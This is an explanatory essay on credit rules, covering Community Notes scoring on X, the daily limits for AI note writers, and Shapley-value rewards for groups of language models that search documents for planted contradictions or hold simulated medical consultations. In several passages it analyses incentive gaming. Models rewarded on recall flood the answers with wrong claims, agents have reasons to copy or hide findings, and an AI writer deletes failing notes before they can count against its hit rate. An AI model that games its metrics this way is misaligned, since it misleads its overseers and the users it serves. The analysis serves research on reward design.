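Raters call a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X then fits a model to all the ratings. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give its formula as

$$r_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u\, g_n$$

Here r is the rating that user u gives note n, μ is a baseline for all ratings, h is how generously the user rates in general, and i is how helpful the note seems to people in general. The numbers f and g place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, so their product is high when the two are on the same side. A program finds the values that best reproduce past ratings, with a penalty on large values, without using any data on raters' politics.

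A note's status depends only on i. The note becomes Helpful, and X shows it under the post, if i is at least 0.4. It becomes Not Helpful if i is below −0.05, and otherwise stays at Needs More Ratings. These are the core thresholds in X's published code, although the working system has added refinements such as separate models for some topics. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

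Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a viewpoint of +1 and twenty have −1, nobody is unusually generous, and μ is 0.3.

| Note | Average rating from the 80 | Average rating from the 20 | Average of all 100 | i | g | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved by one side | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| Moderately liked by both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |

For the first note, the model needs 0.3 + i + g = 1 and 0.3 + i − g = 0, so i is 0.2 and g is 0.5. It attributes most of the enthusiasm to shared views. The second note passes with a lower average and fewer Helpful votes. (These figures leave out the penalty on large values.)

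The penalty matters when only one side votes. If the twenty had not rated the first note, any i and g adding up to 0.7 would fit the ratings equally well. An equal penalty on both would set each to 0.35, and the note would still fail. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X's code also has a filter for notes whose early support is one-sided. It keeps them at Needs More Ratings because people on the other side may still support them.

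### Standing for writers and raters

Contributors earn no money, but their record determines what they may do and how much their ratings count. Newcomers can only rate notes. Under the rule Twitter introduced in September 2022, a contributor's Rating Impact starts at zero and must reach five before they can write notes. Rating Impact rises when a rating matches the status the note eventually receives, and falls when it does not.

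Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a copy of X's documentation from 2024, also defines a score that decides whose ratings count in a second round of scoring:

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

Here, t is the number of valid ratings, and s is the number of those that matched the note's final status. The penalty term h is the number of notes that the contributor rated helpful but other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. A contributor with 14 matches in 20 valid ratings scores 0.70, just above the required 0.66. Rating one abusive note helpful would reduce that score to 0.20. A rating is valid only if the contributor made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a status, so nobody can gain by copying a known result.

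Writers gain standing when a note becomes Helpful and lose it when one becomes Not Helpful. If at least three of their last five notes are Not Helpful, X temporarily stops them from writing. Their ratings count in the second round only if they have at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. A writer with a Writing Impact of ten and a success rate of at least 4% becomes a top writer. Top writers can see which posts users want notes on, and X gives their notes priority when it notifies raters. Miller and colleagues found that only 3.5% of active human writers were top writers in June 2026.

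Credit in Community Notes doesn't depend on changing a verdict. A delta on ChangeMyView records that a reader changed her mind, but Community Notes raters never report what they believed before reading a note. A note correcting a claim that nobody believed can earn as much credit as one that saves people from a scam. The rater who moves a note's score past 0.4 gets the same credit as everyone else who approved it in time. A note that nobody rates earns no credit, unlike an unchallenged claim in an attack graph, which counts as accepted.

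X measured changes of belief through surveys in its pilot. According to Community Notes, people who had read the note were 20–40% less likely to agree with a post's main claim than people who saw the post alone. But these surveys do not affect anyone's standing.

### Most notes earn nothing

Contributors wrote 423,915 notes between September 2025 and March 2026. R Street Institute found that X showed 8.9% of the notes by people and 18.0% of those by AI systems. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* gives a similar overall rate of 10.9%. Raters rejected few of the rest, finding only 4.1% of human notes Not Helpful. Nearly 80% stayed at Needs More Ratings, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of such notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. A good note on a post that few people see will probably bring its writer no credit.

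*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes reaching Helpful status had been falling since May 2024, and warns that repeated failure may drive writers away. Indicator, a news site, found that 63% of people who started writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still writing six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024. These figures don't show how many left because nobody saw their notes.

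Two people who write the same correction can both get full credit. According to its documentation, X scores each note separately, with no deduction for repeating another note on the same post and no bonus for being first. The only check is that raters must approve the second note too. The best available figures on repeat notes come from X's own AI writer, which sometimes tries again when its first note on a post has not yet passed. In June 2026, it submitted revised notes on 1,363 posts and succeeded on 5.7% of them, compared with 7.9–10.5% for first attempts. But these posts may have been harder, since the first note had not yet succeeded on any of them.

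### Do contributors avoid contested subjects?

Raters have little to gain from rating a note that divides people. If the note never receives a final status, their ratings of it are not valid and leave their score unchanged. Someone trying to reach a Rating Impact of five will get there sooner by rating notes that everyone is likely to agree on. For a rater with minority views, the danger is that a divisive note receives the opposite status from the one they chose.

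Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for these effects around the introduction of Rating Impact. They followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after October 1, 2022, and measured the correlation between people's ratings and how closely each note's viewpoint matched their own. The correlation dropped from 0.79 to 0.53, which is consistent with people starting to rate by the expected result instead of their own opinion. Among annotated tweets, the share about controversial topics fell by 3.4 percentage points. Among raters in the minority, the share of ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 points relative to other raters.

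These results are hard to interpret because X relaxed its definition of Helpful at about the same time. In November 2022, it also began showing notes directly under posts, which gave people new reasons to take part. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the comparison between topics descriptive and say it doesn't identify the cause.

*Request a Note* (2025) examined 98,685 posts on which users had requested a note, and found that contributors neglected the political content that requesters emphasized. R Street Institute found that X showed 5.7% of human-written political notes, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes. Writers may avoid politics because notes on it are less likely to be shown, but they may also find it unpleasant or hard to source.

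Critics object that a claim can be false however much people disagree about it. A study of fact-checking across languages, *Community Notes* (2025), warns that the system may neglect contentious claims that anyone could check. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that reached Helpful status within about three hours. The account it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note Not Helpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The article doesn't establish that the subscribers caused the change, but it reports at least twenty similar appeals.

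The people who built Community Notes regard agreement as its purpose. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, who runs the system, recalls that they wanted notes on a topic as polarizing as COVID to be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree". ISD, a non-profit, criticizes the system in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) but accepts part of this view, and thinks trust in the notes might erode if X applied them more often.

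Alimohammadi and colleagues propose to keep the requirement that opposing raters agree but change how X judges raters. They would give more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts accurately, given each person's viewpoint and generosity. A rater who consistently disagreed with the majority would then keep their influence. In a test on old data, the median error in predicting the next week's ratings fell by 28%, though the mean error fell by only 6%. These results do not show that the method selects more accurate notes.

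### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Anyone can build one, but it must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. These check whether the links work, whether the language is abusive, and whether a model predicts that raters will find the notes helpful. After that, human raters judge its notes like any others.

Credit for an AI writer takes the form of permission to write more. Miller and colleagues define its *hit rate* as

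$$\frac{\text{Helpful} - \text{Not Helpful}}{\text{all notes counted}}$$

The two-week version of this rate leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no status, so a writer is not penalized for choosing obscure posts. The daily limit rises steeply with the hit rate:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

A cap also limits how quickly a writer can increase its output. Human writers have a hit rate of about 1.4% on the same measure, and an AI writer with that rate would be allowed about five notes a day.

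This rule discourages redundant and careless notes, but it can also discourage useful ones. Suppose a writer has a hit rate of 20% and starts spending a sixth of its notes on difficult subjects, where its hit rate is 5%. Its overall rate drops to 17.5%, and its limit drops from 500 notes a day to 350. It would do better to withhold the difficult notes, even though some would have passed. The incentive to withhold notes on politics seems small so far. R Street Institute found that X showed 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects, not far below the 18.0% for all AI notes.

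The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, built by the Community Notes team. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using only 22% of ratings. It is this efficient partly because it deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after three ratings. A deleted note still counts in the denominator of the writer's hit rate, but deleting it early enough avoids the subtraction for a Not Helpful status.

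The team trained one of its models on what people had previously found helpful and uses another to reject drafts that raters are unlikely to approve. This is close to using predicted deltas as a reward, and it carries the same risk of judge hacking. Real raters still decide which notes X shows, however. In R Street Institute's data, half of the Not Helpful ratings of AI notes included the complaint that the post did not need a note, often because the AI had fact-checked a joke. Raters accused AI notes of bias or speculation less often than human-written notes. Their approval does not establish that a note is true. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID vaccines entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before AI note writers existed.

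Indicator reported that eight AI writers produced 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and argued that a project meant to give users a voice now depends on a few bots and their operators. Coleman replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". Miller and colleagues add that AI writers helped raise the daily number of Helpful notes by 86% in about a year. On 42% of posts with a Helpful note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues conclude that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. However, some of those posts may never have attracted a human writer.

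### Notes written jointly

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes. When a top writer requests a note, X's AI model Grok drafts one, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. An AI system decides which suggestions to adopt. At launch, contributors needed a Writing Impact of two to make suggestions, according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026). X tells contributors whether their suggestions were adopted and why, but Roboin doesn't mention them earning Writing Impact for adopted suggestions. If they earn none, a contributor who finds the decisive mistake in a draft has reason to write a separate note instead of suggesting a correction.

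*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed every collaborative note up to early May 2026. Only 1.8% reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers and 9.0% of notes by people. Collaborative notes had a median of only five raters, compared with 23 for human notes. The posts may also have been harder, since 76.5% had no other note.

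The suggestions improved the notes. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticized a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgment. De and colleagues examined 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion, and compared the note's general helpfulness, i, before and after. Revisions that included a challenge to the main claim gained 0.085 more than others, which is large relative to a threshold of 0.4.

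X could use the same comparison to credit the people who suggested changes. This would be a belief-shift reward based on the note's score. But when a revision adopts several suggestions at once, X would still have to divide the gain among them. The score is also unreliable with so few ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. A contributor could therefore earn or lose credit because different people happened to rate the new version.

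## Shapley credit for groups of models searching for contradictions

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) had groups of small language models search software documentation for contradictions the researchers had planted. Unlike Community Notes, this task has an answer key to show which contributions deserve credit. The researchers compared the results of training the models under several credit rules, including one based on the Shapley value.

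### Planted contradictions

The documents were reference pages and guides from 16 software projects, divided into snippets of about 1,024 tokens. A model planted each contradiction by rewriting one snippet to disagree with another, and four independent judges had to accept the result as a natural and genuine conflict. Each test set contained 20 contradictions spread over 40 snippets, plus 120 snippets as distractors. The training and test documents came from different projects.

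Each member of a group could search and read the snippets and post messages for the others. It then submitted the pairs of snippets it judged contradictory, quoting the conflicting text from both. The group's answer was the union of its members' claims, so a pair counted once no matter how many members reported it.

Write t for the number of planted contradictions, r for the number of different pairs that the group reported, and h for the number of those that were correct. Recall is h/t, the share of the contradictions that the group found. Precision is h/r, the share of its claims that were correct. The F1 score combines the two:

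$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{r+t}$$

### Three ways to reward the same run

He and colleagues illustrate the credit rules with an example that has three members and four contradictions, where the score adds 1/4 for each correct claim and subtracts 1/16 for each wrong one. Member 1 reports two real contradictions, p₁ and p₂. Member 2 reports p₁ and one wrong pair, and member 3 reports three wrong pairs. The group has two correct claims and four wrong ones, for a score of 2/4 − 4/16 = 0.25.

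| Member | Claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁, p₂ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 2 | p₁, one wrong | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 3 | three wrong | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |
| Total | | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

Rewarding each member for its own success gives credit for p₁ twice. Team reward gives member 3 as much as member 1, although member 3 only did harm. The Shapley value splits the credit for p₁ equally between the two members that reported it and gives each member the full penalty for its own mistakes.

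The equal division follows from averaging over orders. If k members report the same pair, only the first to arrive adds it to the union, and each of them comes first in 1/k of the orders. The score here is a sum over claims, so a member's Shapley value is a sum too:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{p \in P_i} \frac{w(p)}{k_p}$$

Pᵢ is the set of pairs that member i reported, and kₚ is the number of members who reported pair p. The value w(p) is 1 if the pair is correct and −c if it is wrong, with c = 0.25 in the example.

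The main experiment used F1 as the group's score. F1 is not a sum over claims, so the Shapley calculation needs a score for all 16 subsets of a group of four. A program can compute these scores from the submitted claims and the answer key, so no judge has to evaluate the case 16 times. With F1, the three members in the example would receive 0.395, 0.117 and −0.113.

Each member's reward in training combined the group's score, weighted one quarter, with the member's own Shapley value, weighted three quarters. The Shapley value was multiplied by the number of members so that the average reward equaled the group's score. Members could also pass credit to others by citing their messages.

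### When a doubtful claim is worth reporting

Suppose a member is considering one more claim, which nobody else has made and which is correct with probability q. If the score is recall, a correct claim adds 1/t and a wrong one leaves the score unchanged. The expected gain is q/t, so even a very unlikely claim is worth reporting.

If the score subtracts c/t for each wrong claim, the expected change is

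$$\frac{q - c(1-q)}{t}$$

which is positive when q > c/(1 + c). A penalty of 0.25 gives a cutoff of 20%, and a penalty of 0.5 gives a cutoff of one third.

If the score is F1, the claim changes the expected score from 2h/(r + t) to 2(h + q)/(r + t + 1). This is an increase when

$$(h+q)(r+t) > h(r+t+1), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{h}{r+t} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

A weak group can therefore raise its expected F1 by adding claims that are very likely to be wrong. The untrained groups of four had an F1 of 10.5%, so adding a claim with a 6% chance of being right would have improved their expected score. For a group with an F1 of 80%, the claim would need a better than 40% chance.

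The cutoff also depends on whose F1 determines the reward. Suppose four members have each found a different one of the 20 contradictions, with no mistakes, and one of them has another guess with a 10% chance of being right. That member's own F1 is 9.5%, so the cutoff is 4.8% and the member should guess if it is rewarded for its own success. But the group's F1 is 33%, which puts the cutoff at 16.7%, so the guess lowers the group's expected score. He and colleagues use this difference to explain why rewarding members for their own success can harm the group.

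### What training changed

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, in groups of four for 40 steps. They then tested it on 16 sets of unseen documents with two random seeds. These are the results for groups of four:

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| Own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Team reward | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
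| Imitating successful attempts | 7.8% | 30.9% | 12.3% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

These percentages imply that an untrained group made about four claims, of which one or two were right. After training with team reward, a group made about eleven claims and found slightly more contradictions, but most of the additional claims were wrong. After training with Shapley credit, a group made about three claims, of which nearly two were right, but it still missed more than 90% of the contradictions.

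The improvement in F1 was smaller in larger groups. In groups of eight, Shapley credit raised precision from 33.9% to 49.7%, but F1 only from 19.5% to 20.1%. An untrained group of eight had a higher F1 than a trained group of four, but required running twice as many models.

Training the model on its own success more than doubled its F1 when it worked alone, but groups of the trained model did worse than groups of untrained models. A developer who tested only single models would have concluded that the training had worked.

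Overclaiming was most extreme in a separate run that rewarded each member for its own recall, which does not penalize wrong claims. Claims per run rose from 0.8 to 36.0 within about 30 steps, while precision fell from 0.34 to 0.05. He and colleagues measured this on the training documents, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, but they match the prediction that recall rewards any guess.

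Shapley credit does not correct a bad scoring rule. In another run, the researchers combined it with a more lenient measure that rewards long lists of pairs. Claims per run rose from 2.1 to 17.7, and precision on new documents fell from 0.33 to 0.12. A scoring rule that is too strict makes the model report too little. With a penalty of 0.5, precision in training rose from 0.28 to around 0.5, but the model also stopped reporting many real contradictions because it was seldom confident enough to pass the cutoff of one third. The group loses these withheld arguments even though the models holding them are trying to help.

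The cutoffs do not explain why Shapley credit produced higher precision than team reward. In the example of the 10% guess, the cutoff is about 11% for the Shapley value under F1, between 4.8% for own success and 16.7% for team reward. If members responded perfectly to their rewards, team reward would make them the most cautious. Noise is a more likely explanation. Under team reward, a member that makes a wrong claim often earns a high reward because its teammates did well, and 40 steps may be too few for the model to learn that the claim did harm.

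The experiment also used only one small model, and two evaluation seeds can't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Every reward required an answer key that lists only planted contradictions, so a member that found a genuine mistake in the original documentation would lose credit for it. The members had no judge to persuade, so they couldn't engage in judge hacking. Shapley credit did worse in a different experiment, on medical consultations.

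### Credit for leading someone else to a finding

A Shapley value calculated from submitted claims leaves out the help members give each other. Suppose member 1 posts a passage from the documentation, and member 2 notices that it conflicts with something else and reports the pair. Removing member 1's claims from the union changes nothing, so member 1 receives no credit, although member 2 might never have found the contradiction alone. Measuring member 1's help would require rerunning the search without member 1.

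He and colleagues tried to solve this by moving half of each member's positive share to the members whose messages it had cited. They tested this in a version of the task where it should matter most, because each member can open only some of the snippets and can find many of the contradictions only through other members' messages.

After 20 steps, training raised F1 by 3.0 points with citation credit (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.2) and by 2.5 points without it (0.2 to 5.0). Recall rose slightly less with citation credit, by 1.9 points compared with 2.2. Passing credit along citations added no measurable gain, and it may discourage citation, since a member that cites nobody keeps its whole share.

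### Copying a finding

Members of these groups tend to converge even without training. In groups of 16 larger models that shared a message board, members built on whatever was posted first, and the groups reported fewer different pairs than models working separately. He et al. say that Shapley credit "removes the incentive to copy", because models that report the same finding share the credit for it.

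Their own example shows that Shapley credit only weakens the incentive to copy. If a fourth member joins, does no searching and copies p₂, which only member 1 had reported, the group's score stays at 0.25. Member 1 and the copier now share the credit for p₂, so member 1's reward drops from 0.375 to 0.25. The copier earns 0.125, which is less than the 0.25 it would earn under own success but more than the zero it would earn by staying silent. With F1 as the score, the copier would earn about 0.16 out of a group total of 0.40.

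A new finding would earn the copier twice as much, but new findings are rare. Even after training with Shapley credit, four members together found fewer than two of the 20 contradictions. Reading a message takes much less effort than searching, so a reward-maximizing member should copy whatever looks correct and search in the remaining time.

Shapley credit also gives members a reason to hide findings. Member 1 loses a third of its reward if another member copies p₂, whereas under own success it would lose nothing, so it does better to keep p₂ off the message board until everyone has submitted. Hiding findings would do the most harm when members can't open each other's snippets and depend on messages. The published counts of claims and their precision do not show whether the trained members copied or hid anything.

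Copies of one model can learn to take credit from each other, although their Shapley values always add up to the group's score. Training reinforces each member's actions according to that member's own reward. If copying another member earns more than silence in most runs, the shared model will learn to copy, without any gain to the group.

### One arguer under several names

Copying has a larger effect in the parcel case, where the photograph (A) earns 2/3 and the log (B) and lease (C) earn 1/6 each. If someone else submits a copy of the photograph, the copier and the original holder each earn 5/12, while the log and lease drop to 1/12 each. The log and lease can now change the verdict only if both come before both photographs, which happens in one sixth of all orders.

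If both copies come from one person using two names, that person keeps the combined 5/6. With m names, the other two contributors are left with a combined share of

$$\frac{2}{(m+1)(m+2)}$$

Ten names would reduce it to about 1.5%. In training, a model can't add names because the developer sets the size of each group, but anyone can open a second account on a public forum.

Most research on this problem concerns markets for training data, which sellers can copy at no cost. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes two sellers with identical data who each receive half of a payment. If one of them enters the same data again while posing as a third seller, their total share rises to two thirds, although the buyer gets nothing new.

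Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that when contributions are substitutes, a player never lowers their total Shapley value by entering an exact copy under a second name. The second name gives the player another chance to come early in a random order, when a contribution is worth most. In their example, a player adds 3 if nobody else has joined, 2 on average after one other player, and 1 after two others. The player's total Shapley value is 2 with one name and 7/3 with two names.

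When pieces of evidence are complements, a person can gain by dividing evidence instead of copying it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two contributions that are both necessary, like the log and the lease when there is no photograph. Each earns 1/2. Suppose the log has two pages, one with the date and one with the address, and the judge needs both. If its holder submits the pages under different names, there are three necessary contributions worth 1/3 each, and the holder earns 2/3 instead of 1/2. Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no rule can both give every listed name its exact Shapley value and prevent people from profiting by using extra names.

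### Repairs and what they cost

Any repair therefore has to give up something. One option is the *Banzhaf value*, another measure of voting power, which averages a contributor's marginal effect over all subsets of the others with equal weight. Han and colleagues prove that for substitutes, adding one copy of a contributor leaves that contributor's total Banzhaf value unchanged. In their example, the total is 2 under either one or two names, and their formula gives 1.5 under three.

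The drawback of Banzhaf values is that they need not add up to the group's score. In the parcel case they are 3/4 for the photograph and 1/4 for each document, for a total of 5/4 of the verdict's value. If two more people submit the photograph, the total falls to 11/16. The designer therefore can't plan a fixed budget, and rescaling the values to fit a fixed budget can bring back the gain from false names. Han and colleagues also discuss a "Robust Shapley" value, which need not add up to the full score either.

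Resistance to false names also differs from resistance to copying other members. In the contradiction task, the fourth member that copied p₂ would earn 0.125 under the Banzhaf value too. The difference reward gives the copier nothing, because removing the copy changes nothing. But it also stops crediting member 1 for p₂, since the group would still have the finding without member 1. A rival could therefore copy a finding to wipe out another member's credit for it without losing any credit itself.

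A second approach treats near-copies as a single contribution. Burnat and Davidson use software to group similar items into clusters and keep one representative of each. They calculate a Shapley value for each cluster and divide it among the accounts that contributed to it. Nobody gains by using false names if every copy ends up in the same cluster as its original, the representative stays the same, and extra names don't increase anyone's share within the cluster.

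They tested this on a simulated data market with eight sellers. When one seller split its data among three accounts and added duplicates, it earned 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times that amount with clusters. But when the seller split its data without adding duplicates, it earned 1.61 times the honest amount with clusters and 1.60 without them. Nothing in the data showed that the three accounts had the same owner, and the method worked only when the researchers gave it that information.

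Clustering also requires a threshold for how similar two items must be to count as copies. For news articles, a threshold of 0.90 or lower removed the attacker's gain, but at 0.95 or higher the attacker earned up to 1.78 times the honest amount. For images, thresholds of 0.90 and above worked. If the software often puts independent sellers in one cluster and divides the credit equally among accounts, false names become more profitable than with no defense. In one simulation with many false merges, the attacker earned 2.46 times the honest amount.

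Arguments would be harder to group than data. A sentence that places a delivery at 12 Mill Lane looks almost identical to one that places it at 21 Mill Lane, but the two support different verdicts. Two wordings of the same objection, meanwhile, may share few words. The contradiction task avoids this problem because two claims are the same exactly when they name the same pair of snippets.

Even perfect clustering doesn't determine who deserves the credit for a cluster. Dividing the credit equally rewards copiers. Giving it all to whoever posts first rewards only the original, but this requires a reliable record of who came first. It also encourages rushing and gives nothing to anyone who found the same thing independently a minute later. Burnat and Davidson mention a *priority-aware* Shapley value that accounts for the order of originals and copies more gradually, but it also depends on an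 accurate record of that order.

These are the results in the parcel case:

| Rule | Photograph submitted once | One person submits it under two names | Another person copies it: copier's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 5/6 | 5/12 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters, equal division | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Clusters, first to post takes all | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

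A designer can also keep the Shapley value and change the score it divides. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tests this with two parties who train a model to recognize handwritten digits. One has examples of 0 and 8, and the other has examples of 2 and 8 and submits up to four extra copies of its data. When the score is the model's accuracy, the copying party's total share rises with each copy and the honest party's falls. With a specially designed score, the two parties' totals stay equal. But the Shapley value then divides this score instead of the accuracy, and a designer rewarding arguments this way would have to invent a suitable score for verdicts.

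### When hiding a document pays

Crediting each document instead of each person, so that names don't matter, can reward people for hiding what they have, as *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) shows. Suppose there is no photograph. One person holds the courier's log, and another holds both the lease and an electricity bill, either of which shows who lives at 12 Mill Lane. The log earns 2/3 and the lease and the bill earn 1/6 each, so the second person receives 1/3. If that person hides the bill, the log and the lease are equally necessary and earn 1/2 each.

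In *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically*, Dütting, Henzinger and Weber (2009) found the same problem in a model of people who earn money by recommending a product. A recommender with several "purchase arguments" can earn more by leaving some out. They adopted the fix Ohta and colleagues had proposed.

That repair calculates Shapley values once, over all the documents that anyone might hold, and then divides the value of each actual verdict in the same proportions. The log and the lease therefore always receive credit in the ratio 4 to 1. If the second person hides the bill, that person receives 1/5 for the lease, less than the 1/3 for revealing both. But when only the log and the lease exist, they receive 4/5 and 1/5 even though the verdict depends on them equally, so interchangeable contributions no longer receive equal credit.

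It also sometimes gives credit to documents that contribute nothing. Ohta and colleagues prove that any rule must sometimes do this if it always distributes the full score and never rewards hiding documents. Suppose documents a and b settle a question together, and so do c and d. If only a, b and d are available, d is useless, so a rule that gives useless documents no credit must give the full score of 1 to a and b. When all four are available, someone who holds a, b and c could therefore get 1 by hiding c, so revealing all three must give them at least 1. The same reasoning applies to each of the four possible sets of three documents. Each document belongs to three of these sets, so three times the total credit must be at least 4. The total must then be at least 4/3, which exceeds the full score of 1.

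The repair needs a list of every document that anyone might hold. A developer who planted the contradictions has such a list, but a judge in an open debate does not. Ohta and colleagues also assume that no two people can submit the same document, so their rule does not protect against copying.

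## A medical consultation in which Shapley credit did worse

Shapley credit gave the best results in the search for planted contradictions but came last of three credit rules in simulated medical consultations. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used credit to decide which remarks from past consultations to turn into advice for later ones. The models' weights never changed, so the credit rule could affect the results only through that advice.

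### Thirty consultations turned into advice

The task was to diagnose rare diseases from patient records in a benchmark of 2,185 cases covering 421 diseases. A coordinating model chose three specialists from a list of 24 hospital departments. All of them were GPT-5 with different prompts. Each specialist proposed ten diagnoses, read a summary of the others' changes, and revised its list, for up to three turns. The coordinator then ranked the ten most likely diseases.

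To produce the advice, Hu and colleagues scored the remarks from 30 consultations and kept the highest-scoring quarter, which is fewer than 70 remarks if each specialist spoke once a turn. A language model rewrote each of these as a short rule. Under one rule, specialists who see a white pupil should first establish whether the problem is in the lens or the retina. In later cases, the system searched for the most relevant rules and added them to the specialists' prompts.

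The score of specialist i's remark in turn t was

$$r_{i,t} = \lambda\, s_{i,t} + (1-\lambda)\, G\, \gamma^{R-t}\, c_{i,t}$$

Here s is a judge model's rating of the remark, G is the team's final result, and R is the number of turns. The factor γ gives later turns more weight, and λ balances the two terms. The credit rule determines only c, the specialist's share of the credit for that turn. The simplest rule, which Hu and colleagues call naive, divides the credit in proportion to the judge's ratings:

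$$c_{i,t} = \frac{s_{i,t}}{\sum_j s_{j,t}}$$

The other two rules first give each specialist a credit q, which is either a difference reward or an estimated Shapley value, calculated from the team's score F on that turn. An exponential formula then converts these credits into shares:

$$c_i = \frac{e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta q_j}}$$

A larger β gives more of the credit to whoever has the highest q. These are the results:

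| Credit rule | Correct disease ranked first | In the top three | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 39% | 51% | 61% | 75% |
| Difference reward | 40% | 53% | 61% | 74% |
| Shapley estimate | 35% | 49% | 59% | 75% |

The best comparison team without advice ranked the correct disease first in 35% of cases and in the top ten in 70%. The advice chosen by Shapley credit did not improve on that team's first-place rate, though it did improve on its top-ten rate. A single GPT-5 model reasoning step by step ranked the correct disease first in 39% of cases and in the top ten in 64%.

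### Decisive remarks and consensus-keeping

Hu and colleagues found that Shapley credit tended to select remarks about the discussion itself, such as advice to "maintain cross-specialty consensus". The naive rule more often selected diagnostic advice, such as when to rank methylmalonic acidemia above propionic acidemia, a similar metabolic disorder. They argue that a decisive inference matters a lot in some combinations of specialists and little in others, so averaging dilutes its credit, while a remark that helps slightly in every combination keeps its credit. Advice about consensus does little to determine which disease ranks first, which fits the nearly equal results for the top ten.

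A small example shows when this happens. Suppose one specialist's decisive remark raises the turn's score by 0.6, and the other two each summarize the discussion. Either summary raises the score by 0.2, but the second adds nothing to the first. With β = 5, the shares are:

| Rule | Credit for the decisive remark | Credit for each summary | Decisive remark's share | Each summary's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
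| Difference reward | 0.6 | 0 | 91% | 4.5% |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 7% |

The decisive remark's share of the credit falls here because the summaries, which are substitutes, now earn something under the Shapley value, but the credit for the remark itself is not reduced. Averaging does reduce the credit for a decisive remark that depends on a colleague's finding. If the remark and the finding are worth 0.6 together and nothing apart, each earns 0.6 under the difference reward but only 0.3 under the Shapley value.

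### Three other explanations

Noise could also explain the result. Hu and colleagues estimated Shapley values from a sample of random orders, and they note that such estimates vary a lot unless the sample is large. In the parcel case, for example, the log changes the verdict in one order out of six, so an estimate from five random orders has a 40% chance of giving it no credit. The main text of Hu and colleagues' paper does not say how many orders they sampled.

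But three specialists have only six possible orders and eight possible subsets, so sampling is unnecessary. An exact calculation could be less noisy than the difference reward. Suppose each measurement of F has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, because the models respond differently on each rerun. The difference reward subtracts one measurement from another, so its error is about 1.41σ. The exact Shapley value averages four such subtractions, so its error is about 0.75σ. If noise caused the poor result, exact calculation might have fixed it.

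The choice of F is a second possible cause. Hu and colleagues suggest using F to measure how much a turn increased consensus or narrowed the list of possible diseases. If F measures consensus, a rule that credits consensus-keeping is working correctly, and the designer has chosen the wrong objective. The difference reward ignored the summaries in the example only because there were two. If only one specialist had written a summary, both rules would have given it a credit of 0.2. The final diagnosis affects the score only through G, which is the same for all specialists in a case. When the team fails and G is 0, the credit rule has no effect.

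The third possibility is chance, since the published comparison has no error bars. The number of test cases is unclear, but another experiment in the same paper used 1,122. With that many cases for each rule, treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the five-point gap between the difference reward and Shapley credit would be about 1 to 9 points. The interval for the one-point gap between the difference reward and the naive rule would be about −3 to 5, so that ranking could easily be chance. These intervals also don't account for luck in which 30 consultations supplied the advice, and another 30 could have produced a different order.

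### Shapley values for single remarks

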